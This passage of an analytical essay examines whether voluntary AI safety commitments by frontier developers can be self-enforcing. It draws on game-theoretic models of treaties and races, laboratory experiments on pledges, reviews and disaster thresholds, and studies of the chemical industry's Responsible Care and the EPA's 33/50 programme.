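In the repeated game, the threat meant to deter companies from breaking the promise is weak because carrying it out leaves the punishers worse off. After one company breaks its word, the other four are supposed to stop giving, which leaves them with 10 each instead of the 16 they would get by continuing to give. A company that expects them to forgive it can therefore hold back and collect 26 in every round.

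The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for treaties on shared resources such as the climate and the ozone layer. No third party can force a country to join such a treaty or stay in it, and Barrett observes that a country does best if the others cooperate and it does not. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models, and in both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. In the first model, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the conduct of outsiders all depend on one another. The second is a repeated game in which countries can make only threats that they would not want to renegotiate when the time came to carry them out.

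The five-company game is simpler than either model but shows the reason. When *k* companies give, each of them receives 4*k*, so giving beats the 10 they would have without any agreement only if at least three take part. Consider what happens when one company thinks about leaving:

- From a group of five, it expects the other four to carry on, because 16 is better than 10. It gets 26 instead of 20, so it leaves.
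- From a group of four, it expects the other three to carry on with 12 each. It gets 22 instead of 16, so it leaves.
- From a group of three, it knows that the remaining two would get only 8 each and would stop. It would fall from 12 to 10, so it stays.

The agreement settles at three members, who get 12 each, while the two outsiders get 22 each. Changing *m*, the value that cooperation creates, has a perverse effect on the number of members.

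| Value created per unit, *m* | Each company's payoff if all five cooperate | Members of a stable agreement | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 5 | 12 | no outsiders |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 16 | 26 |

The agreement has the fewest members when full cooperation would bring the largest gains. All five companies stay only if cooperating is barely better than not cooperating. When cooperation could quadruple everyone's payoff, two companies benefit from keeping the agreement even on their own, so the other three can leave without ending it.

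This is a reason to be wary of agreements that every company joins. All six companies invited to the White House accord in September 2026 could sign because, as critics complained, it committed them to little beyond existing practice. The calculation leaves out other motives, though, such as staying on good terms with the government. It also assumes that companies are identical and that a company that leaves loses only the others' cooperation. An agreement that took effect only once a set number of companies had joined, or one that held a deposit, would change the calculation.

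### Payments that replace other payments

Pooled funds also have an additionality problem, because a company can pay everything it pledged and leave the total amount of research unchanged. The economist Peter Warr proved a result of this kind in 1983, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it.

The linear game cannot show the effect, because nobody in it gives anything voluntarily and there is no spending to displace. Suppose instead that each of five companies has 12 units, keeps some for its business and spends the rest on safety research that all can use. Each wants a balance of the two, so its satisfaction is the money it keeps multiplied by the total research that all five pay for. It spends more on research as long as the money it keeps exceeds the research total, and stops when the two are equal. With five identical companies, each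 keeps 10 and spends 2, and the total comes to 10. (They would all be better off if each spent 6 and the total were 30, but none of them has a reason to go that far alone.)

Now a pooled fund collects 1 unit from each company and spends the 5 units on the same kind of research. If the companies changed nothing else, total research spending would rise to 15 and each company would have 9 units left for its business. That is more research and less money than any of them wanted, so each cuts its own research spending from 2 to 1. The total returns to 10, so the fund adds no research even though every company follows its rules.

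Moving money between the companies doesn't raise total research spending either. If company A must give 1 unit to company B, A spends 1 on research and B spends 3, so the total is still 4. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a general version, in which each contributor's choice depends on its own wealth plus what the others give. Adding up these choices shows that total giving depends only on the contributors' combined wealth, which a transfer among them doesn't change.

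The limits of this effect are more useful for designing a fund than the effect itself. It holds only while each company's payment is smaller than what the company was already spending. If the fund collected 3 units from each company, the companies would cut their own spending to nothing and the total would still rise to 15. Money from outside the group also raises the total, but in this example a philanthropist's gift of 5 would raise it only from 10 to about 10.8, because the companies would spend less themselves.

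The companies must also regard the fund's research as a perfect substitute for their own. A developer that pays university researchers to criticise its methods gets something different from what its own staff provide, so it has less reason to cut its internal budget. Donors who value giving for its own sake, a motive economists call warm glow, also cut back less. Good publicity could have the same effect on a company. Barbieri and Malueg find that, with private information, crowding out can be less than, exactly or more than one for one. Andreoni found incomplete crowding out in a laboratory test, reported in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*.

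Even so, the result fits the AI funds well, because frontier developers probably spend far more on their own safety research than they have paid into the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project. Their contributions are therefore small enough to come out of an existing budget.

### Safety as a coordination problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that a company always gains by letting the others be careful. Unsafe products drive away customers, bring lawsuits and damage a company's reputation, and many of the people who run and staff AI companies want to avoid harm for its own sake. The three researchers, all then at OpenAI, believe that many companies would like to be more careful than competition allows.

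Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and they define the term more broadly than usual. On the older definition, a company does better by holding back regardless of what the others do. On theirs, a company's best choice can depend on what it expects the others to do. Their definition therefore also covers the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch the stag only together and each prefers to join if the others will.

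A small change turns the five-company game into a coordination game. Suppose that the only company without safeguards loses 10 units because customers, staff or courts single it out, while a company that does the same as everyone else loses nothing. A lone free rider now gets 16 units instead of 26, which is less than the 20 it would get by giving, so each company does better by giving if the others give. But if no other company gives, a company that gives still gets only 4 units instead of 10, so they may all continue not to give.

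What the company does depends on how far it trusts the others. If they all give with probability *p* and all hold back otherwise, giving is worth 20*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and holding back is worth 16*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Giving is better if *p* is above 0.6. Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, and each matches a term in this comparison. One is trust, which is *p*. The others are a higher payoff from joint care, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting careful rivals, and a worse result when everyone is careless. If the loss for standing out by holding back rose from 10 to 16, giving would be better at any *p* above 0.375.

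In this game an unenforced promise can work by raising the others' estimate of *p*. Once all of them trust one another enough, none gains by breaking its word. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 statement by OpenAI as an example of a promise meant to calm a race. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Askell and colleagues add that a loss of trust can also lead to further loss, and that a company may not be able to tell whether another is keeping an agreement. A vague promise therefore does little to raise the others' estimate of *p*, even when the company making it is sincere.

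The market rewards some companies for safety more than others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) predicts that companies that build products on someone else's language model will compete partly on safety, and will generally invest more in it than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates. Frontier developers are mostly suppliers, so pressure from customers alone may not turn their dilemma into a stag hunt.

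The risk of disaster also affects which game the companies are in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race, and safety research advances at half the top speed of development. Pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety research advances, then halves profit growth. Two companies that start level would both do better by pacing only if the danger of racing is equivalent to a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, both are possible, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. More patience and faster safety research favour pacing, but racing can remain possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as development.

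The companies in this model consider only their own lost profits, so a risk too small to slow them down may still be far more than the public would accept.

### Promises with sanctions attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models commitments directly. It starts from the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which two developers compete for a large prize. Ignoring safety makes a developer *s* times as fast, but it may then suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever has done better rather than calculate the best choice, and the researchers work out which behaviour spreads.

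If *s* is 1.5, developers as a group do better by ignoring safety when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, careful behaviour spreads by itself. The range between is a dilemma zone, where developers would do better if they were all careful, but careless ones take over. Both of the earlier games appear in this zone. Up to a risk of about two-thirds, a developer gains by being careless against a careful rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above that, it prefers to be careful if its rival is, but carelessness is still the safer choice if it doesn't know what its rival will do.

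Han and colleagues then let the two developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment counts only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it is slowed down by the other developer or by an institution. Some developers commit and keep their word, and some of these also punish cheats. Others commit and cheat. The rest never commit and are either openly careless or careful anyway. In the part of the dilemma zone with lower risk, the developers that commit, keep their word and punish cheats become the most common. This is partly because they are careful only towards rivals that have also committed, so developers that haven't committed can't exploit them. OpenAI's exception for rivals that release dangerous models without safeguards is based on the same idea.

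Because developers can stay out, the scheme also avoids punishing risk-taking where it would be harmless. When the risk is low, punishing every careless developer suppresses fast work that would have made the group better off.

These results do not support promises with no penalty, though they are sometimes used to argue for voluntary commitments. Cheats appear in the model when punishment reduces the punisher's payoff as much as the offender's, and a promise with no punishment would be even easier to exploit. The commitments that succeed are voluntary to join and binding afterwards, so they are closer to contracts than to the White House accord. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that the conflict shrinks considerably when a few developers have many more connections than the rest, so less regulation may be needed. That finding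 is hard to apply to half a dozen companies that all watch one another.

### Assumptions that decide between the views

The most important disagreement is over whether a developer gains by being the only careless one. The companies' statements don't settle this. Anthropic's revised policy and OpenAI's exception both amount to being careful as long as rivals are too. A company in a stag hunt would mean that sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same without giving anything up if it expected its rivals to be careless. A better test would be whether a company stays careful once it has good evidence that its rivals are being careful. The pauses of 2026 don't provide that test, because OpenAI paused while others carried on. In both games, a company does worse by holding back while its rivals don't, so either OpenAI gave up little by pausing or it had reasons that these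 payoffs leave out.

Whether the race has a finish line also matters. Askell and colleagues consider the case for one speculative and think developers may instead be competing to stay ahead indefinitely, which would give them future rounds in which to punish and reward one another. But δ depends on what the companies themselves believe, so a developer that expects the next model to decide the race will behave as if there were no next round, even if it is wrong.

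Detection depends less on beliefs and is easier to change. A promise about a public release needs hardly any verification, but one about what happens inside a laboratory, such as how much computing power goes to safety or whether agents run without monitoring, could go unkept for a year before anyone outside noticed. An external evaluator with regular access would shorten that delay even if it had no power to punish, provided it could tell the other companies or the public what it found.

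## Laboratory experiments on pledges and shared contributions

Experimenters can observe how people respond to a promise, which game theorists have to assume. They pay volunteers to play games much like the five-company one, let only some groups talk or make pledges, and compare what the groups do. Nobody can make that comparison for a real company. The drawback is that the volunteers are mostly students playing for small sums.

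### Promises made face to face

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) used a game to test whether people keep agreements that no outsider enforces. Some groups could only talk, some could only punish one another, and some could do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives detailed results for this game and later versions of it.

Each player had either 10 or 25 tokens per round. A token earned five cents in a safe investment and could earn more in a shared pool, but the pool's return fell for everyone as it filled up, much as each extra fishing boat reduces the catch of the others. Taking too much out of a shared resource is the same kind of dilemma as paying too little into a shared fund.

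After ten rounds without contact, the experimenters let players talk face to face before each further round. The players then returned to their terminals and decided in private how much to invest. They learned the group's total but not each person's investment, so they could tell that somebody had broken an agreement but not who. Game theorists call such conversation "cheap talk" and predict that it will have no effect.

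Letting players make non-binding agreements had a large effect. With 10 tokens each, groups' returns rose from 37% of the maximum to nearly 100%, and players broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions. With 25 tokens each, cheating was more tempting and the results were more mixed.

| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of the highest possible return | Decisions that broke the agreement |
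|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | −3% | no agreement |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Pay to fine one another, without talking | 39%, but the cost of fining used up the gain | no agreement |
| Talk once, then pay to fine one another | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | not given |
| Write their own agreement and set their own fines (four groups) | 93% | 4% |
| The same, but failed to agree on fines (two groups) | 56% | 42% |

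The groups that chose to write their own rules did best, but this may be a selection effect. Players who can agree on a set of fines may have been more cooperative from the start.

Ostrom also reports that the players never used the threat from the repeated game, where a single breach ends cooperation for good. They scolded offenders instead, and a remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the offender comply again. The other players lose almost nothing by scolding, so they can be expected to do it.

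Researchers disagree about how much fines add to talk. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation in a similar game. They also found that informal agreements worked significantly better, and that adding punishment to those agreements did not improve cooperation further. Both teams agree that talk helps even if nobody can enforce what people say.

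Balliet (2010), *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 measurements of how communication affects cooperation and found an average increase of *d* = 1.01. Here *d* is the difference in average cooperation between people who could communicate and people who could not, divided by the standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a *d* of 1.01 means that the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not.

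Balliet also reports that the effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). A safety framework on a company's website is a written message, and readers cannot question its author. The regular meetings planned under the White House accord are closer to what Ostrom's players did.

The reason talk works is less certain. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, considers two explanations: talking may make people feel they belong to a group, or it may remind them of social norms, such as keeping promises. She favours the second explanation. If she is right, a specific promise should work better than a friendly meeting, because it gives the norm something definite to apply to.

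### Pledges that others grade

Governments set their own targets under the Paris climate agreement and then review one another's progress. Similarly, AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and outsiders grade them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether such reviews make people contribute more.

The players were 195 undergraduates at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five. Each had 5 black poker chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red ones worth €1 each, as well as €19 that they could not contribute but could lose. Every chip contributed paid each player in the group 5 cents. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Each chip after the fiftieth cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, so a group that contributed all 100 faced no risk.

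Each red chip after the fiftieth therefore cost its owner €1 and was worth 45 cents to each player, 5 cents directly and 40 cents in reduced risk. The group gained €2.25 for that euro, but the player who gave it was 55 cents worse off. These proportions are close to those of the five-company game.

Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged an amount and contributed in two stages, and everyone could see all the figures throughout. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, players also gave each other school grades from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

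In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Reviews led players to pledge more but had much less effect on how much they contributed. Contributions were noticeably higher only in the version with the final review, where they rose 19%, from about 58 chips per group to 69. That reduced the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%. With about ten groups in each version, however, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

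A review after the last contribution comes too late to change anyone's decision, so any effect must have come from players expecting it. Barrett and Dannenberg report that players who knew a review was coming proposed higher targets, that higher targets led to higher pledges, and that players who saw high pledges expected more from the others and gave more themselves.

Right after the pledges, players gave better grades to those who had pledged more. By the midpoint, grades depended only on contributions. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks resemble the review right after the pledges, since they reward a company for what it writes down. That early review had no significant effect on contributions in the experiment. Reviewers of AI companies would probably do more good by checking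 later what the companies did.

Reviews also failed to control free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg define as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 most successful of the 39 groups had one free rider in total, while the six worst groups averaged 1.66 each. Other players saw the low contributions and cut their own in the second stage. Seeing everyone's contributions thus helped cooperation when all players were contributing but damaged it when someone was not. Barrett and Dannenberg nevertheless found no sign that reviews did harm overall, and they recommend combining reviews with other measures.

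### Known and unknown thresholds

In that game, each extra chip made the group a little safer. Real dangers may instead have a threshold, below which caution makes no difference. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) studied a game with a threshold, played by groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account did not reach €120 by the end, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had kept.

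A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a group that reaches the target keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only at the 90% risk. Even then, only half the groups reached the target, though the rest came close. Groups generally failed at the two lower risks.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared uncertainty about the size of a disaster with uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. Groups almost always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they did not know how much damage the disaster would do, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold.

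A follow-up experiment by the same two economists helps show why. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes its rules. Players in groups of ten made non-binding proposals and pledges, then contributed once. Each player had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each player €0.05, but everyone lost €15 if the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a random number within a range around 150.

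Suppose a player considers keeping one €1 chip. If the threshold is 150 and the group is about to contribute exactly 150, keeping the chip causes the disaster and costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, keeping the chip raises the risk by only one percentage point, an expected loss of 15 cents. Adding the 5 cents that every chip pays gives the figures in the table.

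| Threshold | What a player loses by keeping back a €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips, a player gains by keeping a chip instead of contributing it. In the widest range, each chip a player keeps loses the group of ten €2 in total, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma, whereas with a known threshold they face a stag hunt. Groups stopped succeeding at about the point where keeping a chip became profitable.

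Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer version of the game with 240 people from an Australian university campus, in groups of six with $40 per person. Participants played ten rounds, made non-binding pledges before the first and sixth, and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Groups contributed $119 on average when they knew the threshold was $120, and $101 when they knew only that it was between $0 and $240. An earlier experiment with the same two treatments, played in euros, found similar averages of €121 and €101.

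The groups' success therefore collapsed more than their contributions did. When the threshold was unknown, a purely selfish group would have contributed about $11, and these groups gave nine times as much. But if the threshold turned out to be $120, 90% of the informed groups had given enough, compared with only 30% of the uninformed groups.

Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made little difference, and 40% of these groups would have reached $120. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, contributions in the second half rose significantly and 70% of groups would have reached $120. With ten groups in each treatment, though, the improvement on 30% could still be chance. Only 20% of the groups with the narrowest range gave the $132 ($22 per player) needed to be completely safe.

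Hurlstone and colleagues point out that, across several such experiments, people who know the threshold propose, pledge and contribute roughly the same amounts. People who do not know it pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge. People are therefore more likely to keep an unenforced promise when they can see that a small breach would matter.

AI developers are in a worse position than any of these players. They do not know how much caution would prevent a disaster, or even the range the answer lies in. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* briefly reviews experiments on whether unknown odds are worse than known ones, and finds mixed results. A company can set its own threshold, as OpenAI did with its Critical level, but nothing happens automatically when a model goes slightly past it. Better tests of dangerous capabilities would reduce the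 uncertainty, but the Australian results suggest that a modest reduction may not change behaviour much.

Participants cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold. Developers will therefore probably cooperate more if they believe a disaster is possible, even if they cannot say where the danger begins.

### Deposits and common commitments

The experimenters in Ostrom's game took fines out of players' earnings, but a company that had promised to pay a fine could refuse. One remedy is to collect the money in advance, as the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed in 2009. Each participant pays a deposit and gets it back only after contributing as agreed. In the five-company game, a company gains 6 units by holding back, so a deposit of 7 would make holding back a losing choice.

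A company also needs a reason to pay the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt's scheme takes effect only if everyone pays, and otherwise returns the money. A company that refuses therefore gets 10 units, the same as with no agreement, instead of 20. Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested refundable deposits in a laboratory experiment in 2013. In any such experiment, the software records who contributed. With AI companies, someone would have to judge whether a company had kept a promise about its internal safeguards before returning its deposit, so deposits work best for promises that are easy to check.

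Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested a different remedy in an experiment published in 2021. Players negotiated over contributions to a public good, and they differed in how much cooperation benefited them and how much it cost them. Some negotiated individual commitments, some a set of commitments tailored to each player's situation, and some a uniform commitment that applied to all. The uniform commitment led to the most cooperation, both when commitments were enforceable and when they had to be self-enforcing, but enforcement increased cooperation most under the uniform commitment.

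The five-company game shows why a common pledge helps. A company that raises its own pledge by one unit pays 1 and gets back 0.4. If it persuades the group to raise a common pledge by one unit, it still pays 1 but gets back 2, because the other four pay as well. Safety frameworks are individual commitments. The White House accord is closer to a common pledge because every signatory makes the same commitments, though they are vague.

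Interim targets are a simpler option. In a study that Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, groups were modestly more likely to reach the final threshold if they also had to reach one halfway through the game. The accord's December and January dates could have a similar effect, though a company loses nothing by missing them.

Governments could also tie a promise to something companies want more. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, linked players' contributions to a public good with their cooperation on trade. Whether the link helped or hurt depended on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the public good. A link can fail badly because people who quarrel over the promise may lose the trade too.

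### From students to AI developers

Several features of these experiments make their results too optimistic a guide to how AI companies will behave. Most importantly, everyone in the pledge and threshold games saw every contribution, at no cost and without error, while outsiders often have only a developer's word for what happens inside the company. Ostrom's groups did well with less information, but they still learned the exact total after each round. The players also counted in one currency. Barrett and Dannenberg note that governments express climate pledges in different units, which makes their sacrifices hard to compare. Safety frameworks have the same problem.

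The stakes in the experiments were also much lower than those developers face. The Australian players took home about $20 on average, half of it for turning up, whereas delaying a model can cost a developer a great deal of revenue. Ostrom's results suggest that higher stakes may make pledges less reliable, since the rate of broken agreements rose from 5% to 13% when players had more tokens to cheat with.

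Players in these games did not compete for a prize. A student who contributed less kept more money but did not force the others out of the game. Contributions were added together, so a player who gave more could partly make up for one who gave less. But if a single careless AI developer can cause a disaster, extra caution by the others will not compensate for it.

Other features of the experiment make its results too pessimistic for AI companies. Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew each other only by assigned letters and had one game to learn whom to trust. AI companies deal with each other for years under their own names, and their staff, customers and investors read what reviewers write about them. A developer could lose researchers or contracts over a bad grade, while a student lost nothing. The students also faced no government that could make a pledge legally binding if they broke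 it.

Most of these games gave every player the same resources, whereas frontier developers differ in money, chips and how far ahead they are, which could bias the results in either direction. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three of six players contribute heavily in the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing, which left those three richer. The richer players usually went on contributing less. When players could make non-binding pledges, many more groups avoided disaster, because the richer players used the pledges to signal that they would make up the difference and the poorer players believed them.

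## Measured results of voluntary programmes in other industries

Chemical companies and nuclear power operators have run voluntary programmes for decades, with far more at stake than the small sums risked by players in these experiments. The chemical industry also has good data on harm, because US law requires plants to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners have joined a programme. Economists can therefore estimate the effect of membership, which nobody can yet do for AI.

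### Comparing members with non-members

Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of a chemical annually before its owner joins a programme, and 70 tonnes annually a few years later. Over the same period, a similar plant whose owner never joined goes from 100 tonnes to 80, perhaps because cleaner equipment became cheaper. The estimated effect of the programme is then only 10 of the 30 tonnes. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate because it subtracts the non-member's change from the member's.

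The estimate is right only if both plants would have changed by the same amount without the programme. A selection effect can bias the estimate in either direction, since companies may join because they already plan to clean up or because they are struggling with pollution and want help or cover. To correct for this, economists look for an "instrument", something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the plant they are studying.

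Coglianese and Nash (2016) point out in *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes, that a programme's total effect depends on how many companies take part as well as on the average effect on members.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' shares also fell. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry dropped from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation.

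In October 1989 the chemical industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association had about 180 members. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe Responsible Care as probably the world's leading voluntary environmental programme for a single industry, with versions in 45 countries by 2000.

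The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. These covered the procedures and staff companies should have, but didn't specify how much they could pollute. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in theory have achieved by using less paper in its offices. Each company scored its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature, but nobody outside the company checked it. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled anyone on those grounds in the first decade, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

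AI companies' safety frameworks work in much the same way, since each developer sets its own targets and reports on its own progress.

### Slower improvement among members

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database that began in 1987, to follow 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies until 1996. It added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with that expected for a plant of the same size in the same industry.

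Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. However, companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to be members.

Members also barely sped up once the programme began. After 1990, their yearly rate of improvement rose by less than 2 percentage points, while non-members' rate rose by about 11. Data on members alone would have shown a slight gain, even though their increase was about 9 points smaller than that of non-members.

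King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of activists and regulators to the companies that stayed out. If so, the programme caused part of the non-members' improvement, and comparing members with non-members understates its benefit. The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

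When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, members' relative performance still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that members did not improve faster than others, but weak evidence that they improved more slowly.

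### Correcting for who joined

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted that those tests had accounted for selection. They also distrusted some of the data, because King and Lenox had estimated plants' size in earlier years partly from a production figure that companies reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

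The main instrument relies on companies enrolling all their plants at once. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes more likely to belong to the programme, although nothing about that plant has changed. If plants that enter the programme for such reasons then pollute less than similar plants outside it, the programme is the likely cause.

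Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no such reduction on average among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In several versions of their analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. In the final version, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, the estimated increase in total toxic pollution was 15.9%, equal to about four years of progress.

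Members' average toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. Unlike Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's estimates, these raw figures are not adjusted for other differences between the two groups, such as size, line of business and earlier pollution. The estimates also indicate that the companies that joined were mainly those that found pollution harder to reduce, so an analysis without the instrument would make the programme look worse than it was.

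The instrument could still fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana as well. That would make the programme look better than it was, so it cannot explain the lack of a reduction in pollution. Dow might also respond to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, which would make the programme look worse than it was. The claim that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore safer than the claim that it raised pollution by 15.9%.

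Membership could plausibly make a company less careful. King and Lenox describe the programme as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. After an accident, a member can also point to its membership as proof that it was not negligent, which gives it less reason to spend money on its plants.

Accidents are a partial exception to this poor record. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar correction to data from 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion makes the news and harms the whole industry's reputation, while routine emissions attract much less attention.

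### Certification and expulsion

Outside checks are one remedy for self-scoring, and the American Chemistry Council made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

The results of certification have been disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 members' and non-members' plants before and after certification was introduced, using data from 1996 to 2010. After correcting for selection, it found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136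 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

The lack of measured improvement is more likely to be the result of certifiers checking procedures than of the difficulty of detecting a modest change. Accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could go unnoticed, but plants report emissions every year, so a change there would be easier to detect. Terry Yosie, who ran the programme for the American Chemistry Council, told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. A plant can have an excellent management system and still release as much as before. The White House accord carries the same risk because the external auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, which they can do without being strong enough.

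Certification has a better record in some other programmes. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and independent bodies can certify companies that adopt it. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of US factories, concludes that the standard attracted cleaner companies and that adopting it led to further improvement. In Mexico, however, plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, and after certification they were still fined as often as similar uncertified plants.

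Expulsion would address a different weakness, which is that some companies join to hide a poor record. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that a programme without explicit penalties will probably attract such companies, and will also tempt good members to relax. He draws on research into Responsible Care and on his comparison, with Jennifer Nash, of four trade associations' programmes. He explains that associations rarely punish members because they depend on members' support, fines may break antitrust law, and a punished company can leave. Expulsion therefore deters only companies that value membership.

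### The 33/50 programme and the wider record

In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, a voluntary programme that invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Participating companies got public recognition in return.

The agency measured these cuts from 1988, two years before the programme existed. A company that cut its releases by 30% in those two years had almost met the first target before it joined. The scores for the White House AI commitments have a similar flaw, since they also include actions companies took before signing.

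Economists still disagree about how much 33/50 reduced emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies by Khanna and Damon (1999) and Bi and Khanna (2012) among those that find voluntary programmes effective. They contrast these with a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran and two by Vidovic and Khanna, who attribute only a very small part of the fall in participants' emissions to the programme. This grouping is open to dispute, because other economists cite Gamper-Rabindran's study as evidence that participants cut their emissions more than similar companies did. The editors of a book of case studies write in Resources' *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work* that supporters and critics sometimes draw opposite conclusions about the same programme.

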